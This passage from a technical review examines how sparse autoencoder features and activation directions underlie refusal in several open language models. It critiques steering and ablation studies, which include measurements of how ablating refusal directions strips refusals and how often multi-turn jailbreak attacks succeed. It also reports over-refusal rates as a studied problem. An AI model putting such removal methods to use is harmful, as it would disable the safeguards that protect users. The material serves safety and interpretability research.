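Across all 55 pairs, the cosine and the overlap are almost uncorrelated. Among the eight sets other than CoCoNot safety, unsupported and incomplete requests, every pair shares between 932 and 977 features, while the cosines range from 0.20 to 0.92. If the newer totals are correct and the pairwise counts are out of date, every pair shares at least 893 features, and the overlap varies even less.

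Joad and colleagues can reply, as they do when explaining why the directions differ, that two directions may use the same features in different proportions. If one kind of refusal activates two perpendicular features at strengths of 10 and 1, and another at strengths of 1 and 10, the two refusals share all their features but their cosine is only about 0.2. However, the number of shared features is then little help in judging whether two kinds of refusal work the same way, because it leaves out the proportions that make the directions differ. A core of nearly 900 features would also be about ten times larger than the number active on any one prompt, so two refusals could both draw on this core and have no active feature in common.

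The choice of harmless prompts is a problem here too, because ten of the eleven sets compare their refused prompts with harmless prompts from WildGuard. A feature that is rarely active on WildGuard's harmless prompts but common elsewhere, such as one that responds to odd phrasing, would score well in most of these sets without being involved in refusal. Shuffling the labels "refused" and "answered" within each set and counting the overlap again would show how much of it comes from ties, but would not fix the problem with the harmless prompts. Fixing that would require harmless prompts that match each set in style.

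The features at the top of each list are better evidence because ties at zero can't affect them. Joad and colleagues compared the ten highest-ranked features across their combinations of prompts and found seven that appeared in every list. This is close to the 7 and 10 common features that Yeo and colleagues found in two other models. Lists of ten can share at most ten features, so seven is only a lower limit. The overlap still suggests a small core of shared features, which can't all be harm detectors because they recur for requests that are harmless but impossible.

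The lists offer little support for a long tail of domain-specific features. At layer 20, 87 features appear only on the CoCoNot safety list, 53 only on the list for unsupported requests and 43 only on the list for incomplete requests. The four SorryBench sets, which are closest to domains, have 3, 7, 6 and 7 such features. These counts are too low if ties fill much of each list, and they omit features common to two or three domains. But as the counts stand, most of the set-specific features are associated with the reason for refusing or with a broad mixture of harms. The balance between shared and specific features also depends on SAE size, because a larger SAE may split one feature into several narrower ones.

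### Rebuilding a direction from its features

Joad and colleagues have another argument for a shared core. For each prompt, they summed the contributions of the top-ranked refusal features and compared the result with the refusal direction for that prompt's set. The average cosine similarity was between 0.85 and 0.97. They infer that the eleven directions rely on largely the same features, even though they point different ways.

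The high cosines show that each set's features capture that set's direction, but not that the sets use the same features, because each direction was rebuilt from its own list of features. The directions for humanizing requests and XSTest are about 76° apart, and each set's rebuilt version is typically about 14° from the original. The two rebuilt versions must then be at least 48° apart, so their features, or the proportions of those features, must differ considerably. A direct test would be to rebuild the humanizing direction from features chosen on XSTest, or to rebuild both directions from the features they share.

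The post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes rebuilding a refusal direction from only two features. The rebuilt direction still worked for steering, sometimes better than the original. Two algorithms that search for a small set of features matching a given direction picked out the same two features, as did subtracting the average feature strengths on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones.

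One of the two features activates most strongly on obscene text, and the other seems to respond to apologies. If those descriptions are right, this refusal direction combines a feature for objectionable content with a feature for the wording of a refusal, and neither obviously represents a decision to refuse. A shared decision could still exist in the model, but this direction would be a poor guide to it.

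### What the features' labels can show

To find out what activates the features, Joad and colleagues collected the 20 prompts that most strongly activated each top-ranked feature, marked the words where the feature was most active, and had GPT-4 write a label. GPT-4 then sorted the features into at most four groups and revised each label to fit its group. The team repeated this for a mixture of all four benchmarks and for single categories.

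The recurring features on the mixture have labels such as "harmful content requests", "disinformation & defamation" and "impossible knowledge requests". The features found only in particular categories have narrower labels, such as "crime how-to requests" for crime and "external audio transcription" for unsupported requests.

The labels of several features changed with the prompts. Feature 550 was labelled "commissioned public-harm communications" on the mixture and "unsupported modality request" on CoCoNot's requests beyond the model's abilities. On those unsupported requests, GPT-4 labelled feature 7137, whose label also changed from missing or external content to malware and doxxing, as requests to translate or transcribe attached media. Joad and colleagues take such changes to mean that refusal features depend on context and do not detect fixed categories.

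The labelling procedure alone could produce the same changes. GPT-4 saw only prompts from the chosen category, so a feature that is active whenever the model is about to refuse would get a label about crime when all the prompts concern crime, and a label about audio files when they concern audio. The changing labels do not favour the hypothesis, because we should expect them from a feature for a general decision to refuse, from a feature with several unrelated meanings, or from one that responds to something all the prompts have in common.

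A feature's label can change even when the category stays the same. The earlier version of the paper described feature 14422, found on humanizing requests, as responding to "anthropomorphic expertise queries", and the later version changed this to "exact future predictions".

The labels are just as limited as evidence of what the specific features do. GPT-4 wrote them from prompts alone, so even a feature that prepares the wording of a refusal would have received a label about requests. The fact that nearly all the labels describe requests is therefore weak evidence for the specific-trigger account, in which these features detect a reason to refuse. In a separate exercise, the team gave a language model both the prompts and the replies. The resulting themes included professional and legal disclaimers, refusals that direct the user to crisis support, and statements that the model is only an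 AI without a body. These themes suggest features for wording, but they don't settle the question, because a feature that detects legal risk and one that prepares a legal disclaimer would both be most active on the same prompts, with the same replies.

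## How the choice of autoencoder affects the answer

Whether a refusal feature looks general or specific depends partly on the SAE that contains it. Training does not reward an SAE for giving each of the model's concepts its own feature, so one SAE may have a single refusal feature while another SAE for the same model has a separate one for each domain. The result can vary with the SAE's size, random starting values and training text. Joad and colleagues used ready-made SAEs, so their study doesn't show how much its findings depend on these choices.

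### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. A small SAE might have one feature for refusal, while a larger one has separate features for refusing requests about weapons, fraud and hate speech.

A toy example shows why training favours this. Suppose a model has four perpendicular directions of length 1, for refusal, weapons, fraud and hate speech. The activation for a refused weapons request is (1, 1, 0, 0), for a refused fraud request (1, 0, 1, 0), and for a refused hate-speech request (1, 0, 0, 1). The three kinds of request are equally common, and training minimises

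loss = squared error + 0.1 × number of active features

Three possible SAEs compare as follows:

| Features in the SAE | Squared error | Active features per request | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: mostly refusal, with a little of each topic | 0.67 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Four: refusal, weapons, fraud, hate speech | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Three: refusal with weapons, refusal with fraud, refusal with hate speech | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

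The best direction for a one-feature SAE is (0.87, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29), which is mostly refusal. The four-feature SAE matches the model exactly, but the three-feature SAE has half its loss because each request needs only one active feature. The three-feature SAE has no feature for refusal in general.

The model adds the same refusal vector in all three domains, but counting shared features in the three-feature SAE would suggest that the domains have nothing in common. That vector is still part of each feature's direction. Any two of the features have a cosine of 0.5, and the average of all three points the same way as the small SAE's single feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) makes the same point about punctuation. An SAE with separate features for commas and question marks may have no general punctuation feature, but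 the direction for punctuation is still part of both.

Three separate mechanisms whose outputs had a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.5 would produce exactly the same activations as a shared refusal vector with a topic vector added. No SAE could distinguish the two cases, because an SAE uses only the activations.

Larger SAEs split features in practice. Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work that compared an SAE with one twice its size. In that work, only a third of the larger SAE's features represented new concepts, and the rest resembled features of the smaller SAE. *Tree SAE* (2026) also describes splitting as a problem that gets worse with scale.

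Training an SAE to use few active features can also merge concepts that often occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", into one feature, which researchers call feature composition. Deciding to refuse and apologising may be such a pair. If a model nearly always apologises when it refuses, as GPT-4o did in Li and colleagues' survey, its SAE could represent both with one active feature instead of two. Steering with that feature would change both the probability of refusing and the wording, even if the model computes them separately.

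### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the general feature still exists but stays silent in some cases because a more specific feature has taken over its contribution. Suppose a model refuses 100 requests, 20 of them for hate speech. It adds a refusal vector of length 1 to all 100 activations and a perpendicular hate-speech vector of length 1 to those 20. An SAE can represent this in two ways:

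| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal feature | Strength 1 on all 100 | Strength 1 on 80, silent on hate speech |
| Hate-speech feature | Strength 1 on 20 | Strength 1.41 on 20, with refusal built into its direction |
| Total strength | 120 | 108 |
| Total number of activations | 120 | 100 |
| Error | 0 | 0 |

Both versions rebuild every activation perfectly, so a sparsity penalty favours absorption whether it counts total strength or the number of active features.

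Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, who named the effect, prove a more general result for a penalty on total strength. Let *δ* be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, *p*₁₁ the probability that the general and the specific concept occur together, and *p*₁₀ the probability that the general one occurs alone. The two features then contribute

*p*₁₁(2 − *δ*) + *p*₁₀

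to the penalty, which falls as absorption increases. With *p*₁₁ = 0.2 and *p*₁₀ = 0.8, as in the example, it falls from 1.2 to 1.0. The proof allows the specific feature's direction to grow longer than 1. If directions keep length 1, as they do in most SAEs, the penalty falls only to 1.08, which still favours absorption.

Absorption makes a general refusal feature look less general than it is. In the example, the general feature would be missing from any list of refusal features for hate speech. Setting it to zero would leave refusals of hate speech intact, so that domain would wrongly appear to have its own refusal mechanism. Setting the hate-speech feature to zero would remove the refusal vector along with the topic, so the topic feature would wrongly appear to trigger refusal. Ablating the refusal direction from the activation itself would avoid both errors, because it removes the same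 component whichever feature supplies it.

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in Gemma-2-2B while studying how the model represents the first letters of words. One feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". Instead, a feature for the word "short" supplied the information about its first letter. This feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for S, but the feature was about five times as active as the usual S feature. After the team removed the S component from its direction, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

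Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features, and no choice of size or sparsity eliminated it.

Spelling differs from refusal because the word "short" always starts with S, while a model doesn't refuse every request that mentions hate speech. Chanin and colleagues simulated a looser connection, in which the specific concept occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise. Absorption was partial, and the general feature's strength fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both concepts were present. Joad and colleagues' score records only whether a feature is active, so a drop like this wouldn't change the score unless the strength fell below the feature's threshold. Absorption also can't explain the large overlap they counted, since it makes a shared core look smaller.

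### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, to keep general features while adding specific ones. It contains a series of smaller SAEs, each of which has to rebuild the activation using only the first *m* features:

loss = sum over the nested sizes *m* of ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖²

Here *x̂*ₘ is the activation rebuilt from those *m* features. For Gemma-2-2B, the team used five sizes from 2,048 to 65,536. The early features have to rebuild the activation without the later ones, which pushes them to be general. In the splitting example, if the smallest size had room for one feature, a combined refusal-and-weapons feature would leave an average squared error of 1, compared with 0.67 for the general feature.

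The design greatly reduced both problems on the first-letter test. With about 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active features. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter, while the standard SAE needed three. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

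A Matryoshka SAE is probably a better place to look for a general refusal feature, but finding one there is weaker evidence that the model uses one. The training favours broad features, so it could combine three separate mechanisms with overlapping outputs into one general refusal feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the design doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

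### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired up features across SAEs and counted a pair as a match if the directions and the encoding weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia-160M, a small research model, only 42% of features matched between two SAEs with about 32,000 features each. For Llama 3 8B, 30% matched between SAEs with 131,000 features each. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so a feature with a convincing label may not reappear with another seed.

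Joad and colleagues used SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection for Gemma. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, so finding similar results at three layers of Gemma doesn't test whether those results depend on the seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-k SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, and measured how often individual features reappeared. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% had a match in 5% or fewer. For JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, the figures were 60–62% and 3–5%. Agreement was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study, perhaps because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the features' directions and used smaller SAEs.

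The features that reappeared (the stable ones) were also more important. Removing them damaged the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features did. Unstable features were active less than half as often, and 39% of their labels mentioned parts of words, compared with 11% for stable features.

If refusal features behave in the same way, a general refusal feature that is often active should reappear in most training runs. Rarer features, including any for particular phrases, would be most likely to change. However, Paulo and Belrose found that a fair number of features without a match were active more often than those that all their SAEs shared.

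Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs occupy similar regions of activation space, even though each SAE divides the region differently, so an unstable feature is not necessarily noise. They reproduced this in a simulation with 20 concepts in two dimensions, where individual features reappeared only about 25% of the time. Features for wording could behave the same way. Two SAEs might split legal warnings and moral objections into features differently, but those features might still span the same dimensions along which refusals vary. In GPT-2, however, the region had an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so finding the same region is a much weaker result than finding the same individual features.

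### Training text

The training text can affect whether an SAE has a clear refusal feature. In 2024, researchers trained two SAEs on the activations of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small Alibaba model. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large collection of web text, and the other LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

A single feature from the chat SAE reconstructed the model's refusal direction more accurately than 32 features from the web-text SAE. On 100 harmful requests, ablating the chat feature closest to the refusal direction also reduced refusals more than ablating its web-text counterpart, and slightly more than ablating the refusal direction itself.

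The closest features also seemed to have different meanings. The one in the chat SAE was most active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The one in the web-text SAE often responded to harmful words, such as "bomb" or "terrorists". Someone with only the web-text SAE might conclude that refusal depends on detecting harm, while someone with the chat SAE might conclude that the same model has a general refusal feature. The researchers' explanation was that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains harmful requests, so an SAE trained on it gains little from a feature for them.

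The training text mattered more than which model's activations the SAE reconstructed. An SAE trained on conversations, using activations from the base Qwen model (before its training as an assistant), reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on web text using activations from the chat model. The experiment covered only one small model, with one SAE for each combination of model version and text, so differences between seeds may have contributed. They seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, because these were ReLU SAEs, the type that varied least between seeds in the two studies of seed dependence.

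The large collections of SAEs from 2026 don't clearly solve the problem. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models, but they trained the SAEs on educational web pages. They describe another collection, Qwen-Scope, as covering models without assistant training and as trained on Alibaba's own pretraining text. If the 2024 result applies to these models, neither collection is ideal for finding refusal features.

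He and colleagues also tested a refusal feature, which they found using a single refused request about hacking. Steering Qwen3-4B with it raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 69% to 95% on XSTest but only from 41% to 55% on WildGuard. They suggest that the feature may capture a kind of refusal that transfers unevenly between test sets. This could happen if the SAE had split refusal into separate features by domain, but other differences between the test sets could also explain it. The team lists SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features for Qwen3-1.7B, so repeating the test at both sizes would be a useful first check for splitting.

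### Which findings would survive a different SAE

Using a different SAE would not change the angles between refusal directions, because researchers calculate them from the model's activations without an SAE. A small core of shared refusal features would probably still appear, since two teams have found one across three models, and features that are often active and have large effects tend to reappear when SAEs are trained with different seeds. The core's size is much less certain, because feature splitting and absorption can shrink it, and a small SAE can merge features that a larger one would separate. The number of domain-specific features is even less certain, and a feature's label may apply only to the SAE it came from.

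Failing to find a general refusal feature is weak evidence against a shared decision to refuse, particularly if the SAE is large and was trained on web text. Claims that refusal features are general or domain-specific need support from SAEs of several sizes and seeds, including some trained on conversations. If features don't reappear across SAEs, researchers can compare the dimensions they span.

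Absorption needs its own check, since it could affect every SAE in the comparison. Researchers can look for refused requests on which the general feature is silent and calculate how much each active feature adds along the refusal direction *r*:

contribution of feature *i* = *f*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ·*r*)

In the absorption example, the refusal feature contributes 1 × 1 = 1 on most requests. On hate-speech requests it contributes nothing, but the hate-speech feature contributes 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. If the total stays the same while different features supply it, that would suggest the SAE has split a common refusal vector. Separate mechanisms could still be adding to that vector in different domains, and testing for them requires intervening on the model.

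## What steering and ablation show

A direction or feature can accompany refusal without affecting it, so researchers also intervene on the model. An intervention can change the probability of refusing, P(*R* | *p*), the wording of a refusal, P(*y* | *R*, *p*), or both. Joad and colleagues steered three models along their eleven refusal directions and concluded that the choice of direction mainly affects how a model refuses, not whether it refuses. If correct, this would be good evidence for a shared decision with separate wording. The conclusion fits Gemma fairly well when the steering is strong, but at moderate strengths the choice of direction also affects how often Gemma refuses. The conclusion fits the other two models less well.

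### Steering along the eleven directions

The team tested each direction on the same 200 prompts. For each model, these were 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The model had refused half of each group and answered the other half, so without steering it should refuse 50% of both. The WildGuard classifier, from the makers of the benchmark of the same name, judged whether each steered reply was a refusal.

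With strong steering, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92–100% | 93–100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65–100% | 70–100% |
| Qwen-7B | 50–97% | 47–100% |

The ranges cover all eleven directions. The direction for incomplete requests produced the fewest refusals of harmful prompts in all three models. Without it, the lowest refusal rates for these prompts would be 96%, 88% and 93%. Recomputing Gemma's directions from up to 128 prompts instead of 32 changed no rate by more than 4 percentage points.

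On Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at about their nominal baseline of 50%, but it probably still had an effect. In a separate test, the team steered Qwen along this direction on 25 harmful prompts that it normally refuses, and it stopped refusing 60% of them. If the same share applied to the 50 refused harmful prompts in the main test, only 20 would remain refusals. For the total to stay at 50, Qwen must have started refusing 30 of the 50 harmful prompts that it used to answer, so its response would have changed on 60 prompts.

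### A ceiling at high strength

Joad and colleagues describe the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal as nearly identical for all directions. At the highest strength this is hard to assess, because two directions can both reach 100% even if one is far more effective than the other. The team also steered Gemma at lower strengths, and the table below divides the results between the four ill-posed sets and the seven content-policy sets:

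| Strength | Harmful refused: ill-posed | Harmful refused: content policy | Harmless refused: ill-posed | Harmless refused: content policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–95% | 93–97% | 20–24% | 21–29% |
| 30 | 91–96% | 95–99% | 38–40% | 56–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 99–100% | 47–71% | 96–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 100% | 88–97% | 98–100% |

At a strength of 30, over-refusal ranges from 38% to 82% across directions of equal length. All four ill-posed directions produce less over-refusal than any of the seven content-policy directions. The choice of direction therefore affects whether Gemma refuses, and the directions split into the same two groups as they did by angle. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the curves remain distinguishable at moderate strengths, and that the near-identical behaviour in their main results occurs at high strengths.

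The claim about the trade-off could still be right, because a weaker direction might need more strength to produce the same refusal rates. We can check this by comparing directions at equal over-refusal. At 66% over-refusal, Gemma refuses 100% of harmful prompts with the humanizing direction (at a strength of 60) and 98% with the crime direction (at a strength of 30). The trade-off is nearly the same, but Gemma already refused at least 89% of harmful prompts at the lowest strength, so the directions had little room to differ.

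The first row of the table also looks odd, because a slight push towards refusal should not cut over-refusal from 50% to below 30%. Many of the prompts that Gemma had wrongly refused may have been borderline, and it answered them on a second run, or the team may have used different prompts for these runs. An unsteered run of Llama gave 44% and 26%, where the design implies 50% for both. Comparisons between directions in the same run are probably reliable, but comparisons with the 50% baseline, including the one for Qwen, are less so.

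### Steering with SAE features

The team repeated the steering using SAE features, averaging the directions of the ten highest-ranked refusal features for each set of prompts. At the highest strength, this raised refusal of harmful prompts to 71–100% on Gemma and 59–100% on Llama. It also raised over-refusal to 65–100% on Gemma and 81–100% on Llama. Random sets of ten features had a much weaker effect that did not grow steadily with strength, so the selected features seem to push the model towards refusal.

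The lists of ten share many features, which weakens this result as evidence of a shared mechanism. If two lists share seven features and all the features are perpendicular, the averages of the two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.7. Steering with them should then have similar effects, whatever the other three features in each list do.

The results for Llama also don't look like the effect of a single control for refusal. Joad and colleagues report that refusal and over-refusal both rise steadily with steering strength, but their figures for Llama show exceptions. Raising the strength by a fifth lowered refusal of harmful prompts from 97% to 77% with the features for incomplete requests, and from 98% to 86% with those for hate speech. With the crime features, Llama refused 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones. Strong steering may have degraded the text too much for the classifier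 to recognise some refusals, but this would not explain why harmful prompts were affected more.

### How steering changes the wording

To measure wording, the team took 25 harmful prompts per direction that the unsteered model refused, steered the model, and had a language model sort each reply into one of five framings. The framings were lack of ability, safety or ethics, an unclear request, a refusal with no specific reason, and no refusal. The table gives the most common framing for each direction and its share of replies:

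| Direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | Ability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Incomplete | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Indeterminate | Ability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Ability, 80% |
| Unsupported | Ability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Ability, 84% |
| Seven content-policy directions | Safety, 56–100% | Safety, 68–92% | Safety, 96–100% |

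Gemma refuses these prompts without steering and still refuses nearly all of them with it, so P(*R* | *p*) stays close to 1 while the stated reason changes. The team's rewriting experiment showed that, without steering, Gemma rarely cites a lack of ability. The change in stated reason counts against the simplest account, in which the prompt's topic alone determines the wording.

Llama's wording changed much less clearly than Gemma's. The humanizing direction, which made every Gemma refusal cite a lack of ability, most often produced safety refusals in Llama (12 of 25, or 48%). With only 25 prompts, the true rate could be from about 30% to 67%. The direction for unsupported media most often produced complaints that the request was unclear (10 of 25). On Qwen, one of the eleven directions stopped most of the refusals it was supposed to strengthen. The claim that directions change how a model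 refuses but not whether it refuses therefore holds well for strongly steered Gemma but only partly for Llama and Qwen.

The test also provides little evidence about domain-specific wording. All seven content-policy directions most often produced safety refusals, and the five framings are too coarse to show whether the directions for crime and hate speech led to different wording. The only evidence on this is one example reply per direction. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for unqualified advice added that it was not a lawyer and could not give legal advice. When steered along the XSTest direction, it mentioned a rule against sexually suggestive responses, although neither of the two example prompts was sexual. These replies suggest that steering along a direction can introduce vocabulary from the prompts used to derive it, but the team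 chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

We also can't tell from the change in framing whether the directions carry wording or reasons. In the rewriting experiment, unsteered Gemma refused a question about human taxidermy because the practice is illegal. After steering, it still refused, but for a different reason: as an AI, it could not perform actions in the real world, "including taxidermy". The direction might have supplied the vocabulary of such refusals, or it might have made Gemma treat the request as beyond its abilities and then word the reply as it normally would.

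The team added the SAE directions only while the model read the prompt, only while it wrote the answer, and at both stages. The curves had much the same shape each time, but the team compared only refusal rates. Comparing the wording in the first two conditions would have been more informative for the hypothesis.

### Ablating a direction

Joad and colleagues also ablated various directions and measured how many previously refused prompts from all eleven sets no longer led to a refusal. They report that directions from single categories transfer poorly to other categories, while a direction built from prompts in all eleven sets suppresses refusal broadly. They infer from this contrast that refusal has a core shared across categories.

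The main results and the appendix give these shares of refusals removed:

| Ablated direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category (range over eleven) | 0–14.1% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.9–73.5% |
| "Mixed-source" row in the main results | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |
| Mixed as the team describes it (average of five) | 45.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Mixed in another way (average of five) | 78.9% | 65.5% | 51.4% |
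| One safety benchmark | 75.8% | 60.5% | 87.1% |

The mixed-source row does not match the directions the team says it contains. Its figures for Gemma and Llama are identical to those of the best of five directions mixed in another way. Its figure for Qwen is identical to that of an unmixed direction from one safety benchmark. The directions that fit the description removed only 35% to 46% of refusals on average. The best single-category direction removed more on Llama and Qwen.

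Mixing categories can produce a direction that suppresses refusal broadly, but a direction from a single benchmark does so about as well or better in two of the three models and only moderately worse in Llama. The broad effect therefore does not depend on mixing, which undermines the argument from the contrast.

A shared component is still possible after the row is corrected, and in one respect the evidence for it is better. A mixed direction could work on every category because it contains a separate piece for each. That cannot explain why a direction computed only from harmful and harmless prompts also removes refusals of ill-posed requests. This single-benchmark direction removed 76% of those refusals in Qwen, 53% in Llama and 25% in Gemma, so refusals on different grounds seem to share a good deal in Qwen and less in Gemma.

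The low figures for Gemma's single-category directions are poor evidence for separate mechanisms. The test prompts included each direction's own category, and the direction for incomplete requests removed no refusals, even of incomplete requests, so its result doesn't show a failure to transfer to other categories. Two Gemma directions from the same safety benchmark removed 1.8% and 75.8% of refusals. How the team built a direction evidently mattered far more than which category it came from.

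The figures for Llama may be too high. The team tested it on 256 prompts that a smaller Qwen model had refused, but reported that Llama itself refused 203 prompts. If both counts are right, Llama was already answering at least 53 of the 256 prompts (21%) before any ablation, and these would count as removed refusals. Seven of Llama's eleven single-category figures are below 21%, so ablating those directions may have had no effect.

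### What remains after ablating a safety direction

In another test, the team ablated one safety direction and reran 47 prompts from each set that Gemma had refused. The refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15% on the seven content-policy sets. On the four ill-posed sets, it fell to 34% for incomplete requests and 45% for each of the other three.

Between 55% and 66% of the ill-posed refusals disappeared, though Joad and colleagues describe them as largely intact. They also report that over-refusal fell to nearly zero, which was inevitable because the test used harmless prompts that Gemma had answered to begin with.

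Over half of the ill-posed refusals disappeared in one test of Gemma but only a quarter in the other, so the two tests suggest different amounts of sharing between the grounds for refusal. Both results fall between two extremes. Ablating a safety direction should leave ill-posed refusals almost untouched if each ground has its own mechanism, and should remove nearly all of them if a single direction carries the whole decision to refuse.

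Some of the remaining refusals may not come from any refusal mechanism. A model cannot transcribe a recording that nobody attached, and the WildGuard classifier may count a request for a missing detail as a refusal. When the team tested WildGuard on XSTest, it matched 96% of the labels that three human annotators agreed on. In one disputed case, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what kind of food the friend liked, and WildGuard called the reply a refusal. Such replies are presumably much more common for incomplete requests, so the 34% that remained there may overstate how many refusals survived.

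*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) notes that when researchers remove one part of a model, other parts can compensate, so a refusal that survives ablation is weak evidence that the ablated part played no role.

### A refusal feature found from one prompt

O'Brien and colleagues approached generality differently. They started with a single refusal, Phi-3 Mini's reply to a request for a Molotov cocktail manual, and found fewer than 100 SAE features that were active on at least two tokens of that reply. They set each feature to a high value on 250 WildGuard prompts covering many kinds of harm, and chose the one that raised refusals of unsafe prompts most consistently.

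They tested it in conversations of up to ten turns, in which another model gradually led Phi-3 Mini towards a harmful goal. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded:

| Goal of the attack | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Molotov cocktail instructions | 88% | 45% |
| Malware | 80% | 40% |
| Racist manifesto | 67% | 43% |
| Misleading account of the gender pay gap | 24% | 17% |
| Vaccine misinformation | 22% | 17% |

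The feature worked about as well against requests for malware as against requests for Molotov cocktails, so it is not specific to weapons. This is evidence that refusal has a component shared across domains. However, the team had selected the feature for its effect on a mixture of harms, and a feature that affected only weapons requests would have done badly by that measure. The experiment shows that general refusal features exist, but not that they are typical.

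It is also unclear whether the feature represents a decision. O'Brien and colleagues found it in the text of a refusal, not at the end of the prompt, so it could be a feature for writing in the style of a refusal. Keeping such a feature active might lead the model to start apologising and then continue refusing. Kazei's results suggest that a refusal opener alone would not be enough to make the model continue, but O'Brien and colleagues kept their feature active throughout the reply.

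The steering had large costs:

| Setting of the feature | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
| Moderate | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| High | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |

The first two columns show WildGuard results. The model refused none of the questions in the two knowledge and mathematics tests, so the lower scores come from wrong answers. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. Steering Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal feature had similar but smaller effects. Refusal of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80% and refusal of safe ones from 3% to 12%, while the MMLU score fell from 68% to 59%.

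In a control experiment, steering with a feature for Western philosophy, which the same Molotov refusal had also activated, lowered the test scores by as much or more. In one reply, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. So the damage seems to come from forcing any single feature to a high value, rather than from refusal being deeply entangled with the model's other abilities. This is also a reason for caution about the strongest settings in Joad and colleagues' experiments, since a model that refuses everything at those settings may not be using its normal mechanism for refusing.

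Side effects also vary from feature to feature. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 features in each of four combinations of model and SAE, using ordinary encyclopaedia text. For each feature, he measured how consistently it changed the model's predictions from one text to another:

stability = average over texts of |cos(change on this text, average change)|

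A value of 1 means that the feature always pushes the predictions along the same line. The second measure is the number of later features that changed as a side effect. Simple statistics of a feature, such as how close its direction is to those of other features, predicted both measures to some extent. The most useful statistic differed between models, and the predictions were weakest for Gemma-2-2B. A feature that steers refusal cleanly in one model may therefore have no counterpart that does so in another.

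### Reducing over-refusal alone

In the steering experiments above, refusal and over-refusal rose together. Deng, Nie and colleagues, in *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, tried to change one without the other. They added the directions of individual SAE features to a model's activations, measured the effect on refusal, and identified features associated with answering harmful requests, answering safe ones and triggering refusals. They report that intervening on a single feature reduced over-refusal without reducing safety or general capability, and outperformed earlier methods based on ordinary directions. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, pursued the same goal without an SAE, by ablating a single vector.

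Even if these methods work as described, a model may not use separate mechanisms to refuse harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. Joad and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of refusal have nearly perpendicular directions suggests separate mechanisms, but a single decision with a threshold could also explain why the methods work. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 10, that harmful requests score 15 and that harmless look-alikes score 11. An intervention that lowers every score by 2 brings the look-alikes down to 9, so the model answers them, while harmful requests still score 13 and are refused. Safety appears unaffected even though every score fell equally. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the feature hardly changes the scores of harmful requests, including those close to the threshold.

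### Refusal as competition with an answer

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that strengthening refusal features is often not enough to make a model refuse. They built a test of 900 harmful requests, each disguised as part of a plausible task, and ran it on two Qwen3.5 base models. Earlier SAE steering methods often failed to produce refusals. Some intervened too weakly, and others reduced harmful replies only by making the text incoherent. Counting only harmful replies would make the incoherent text look like a success.

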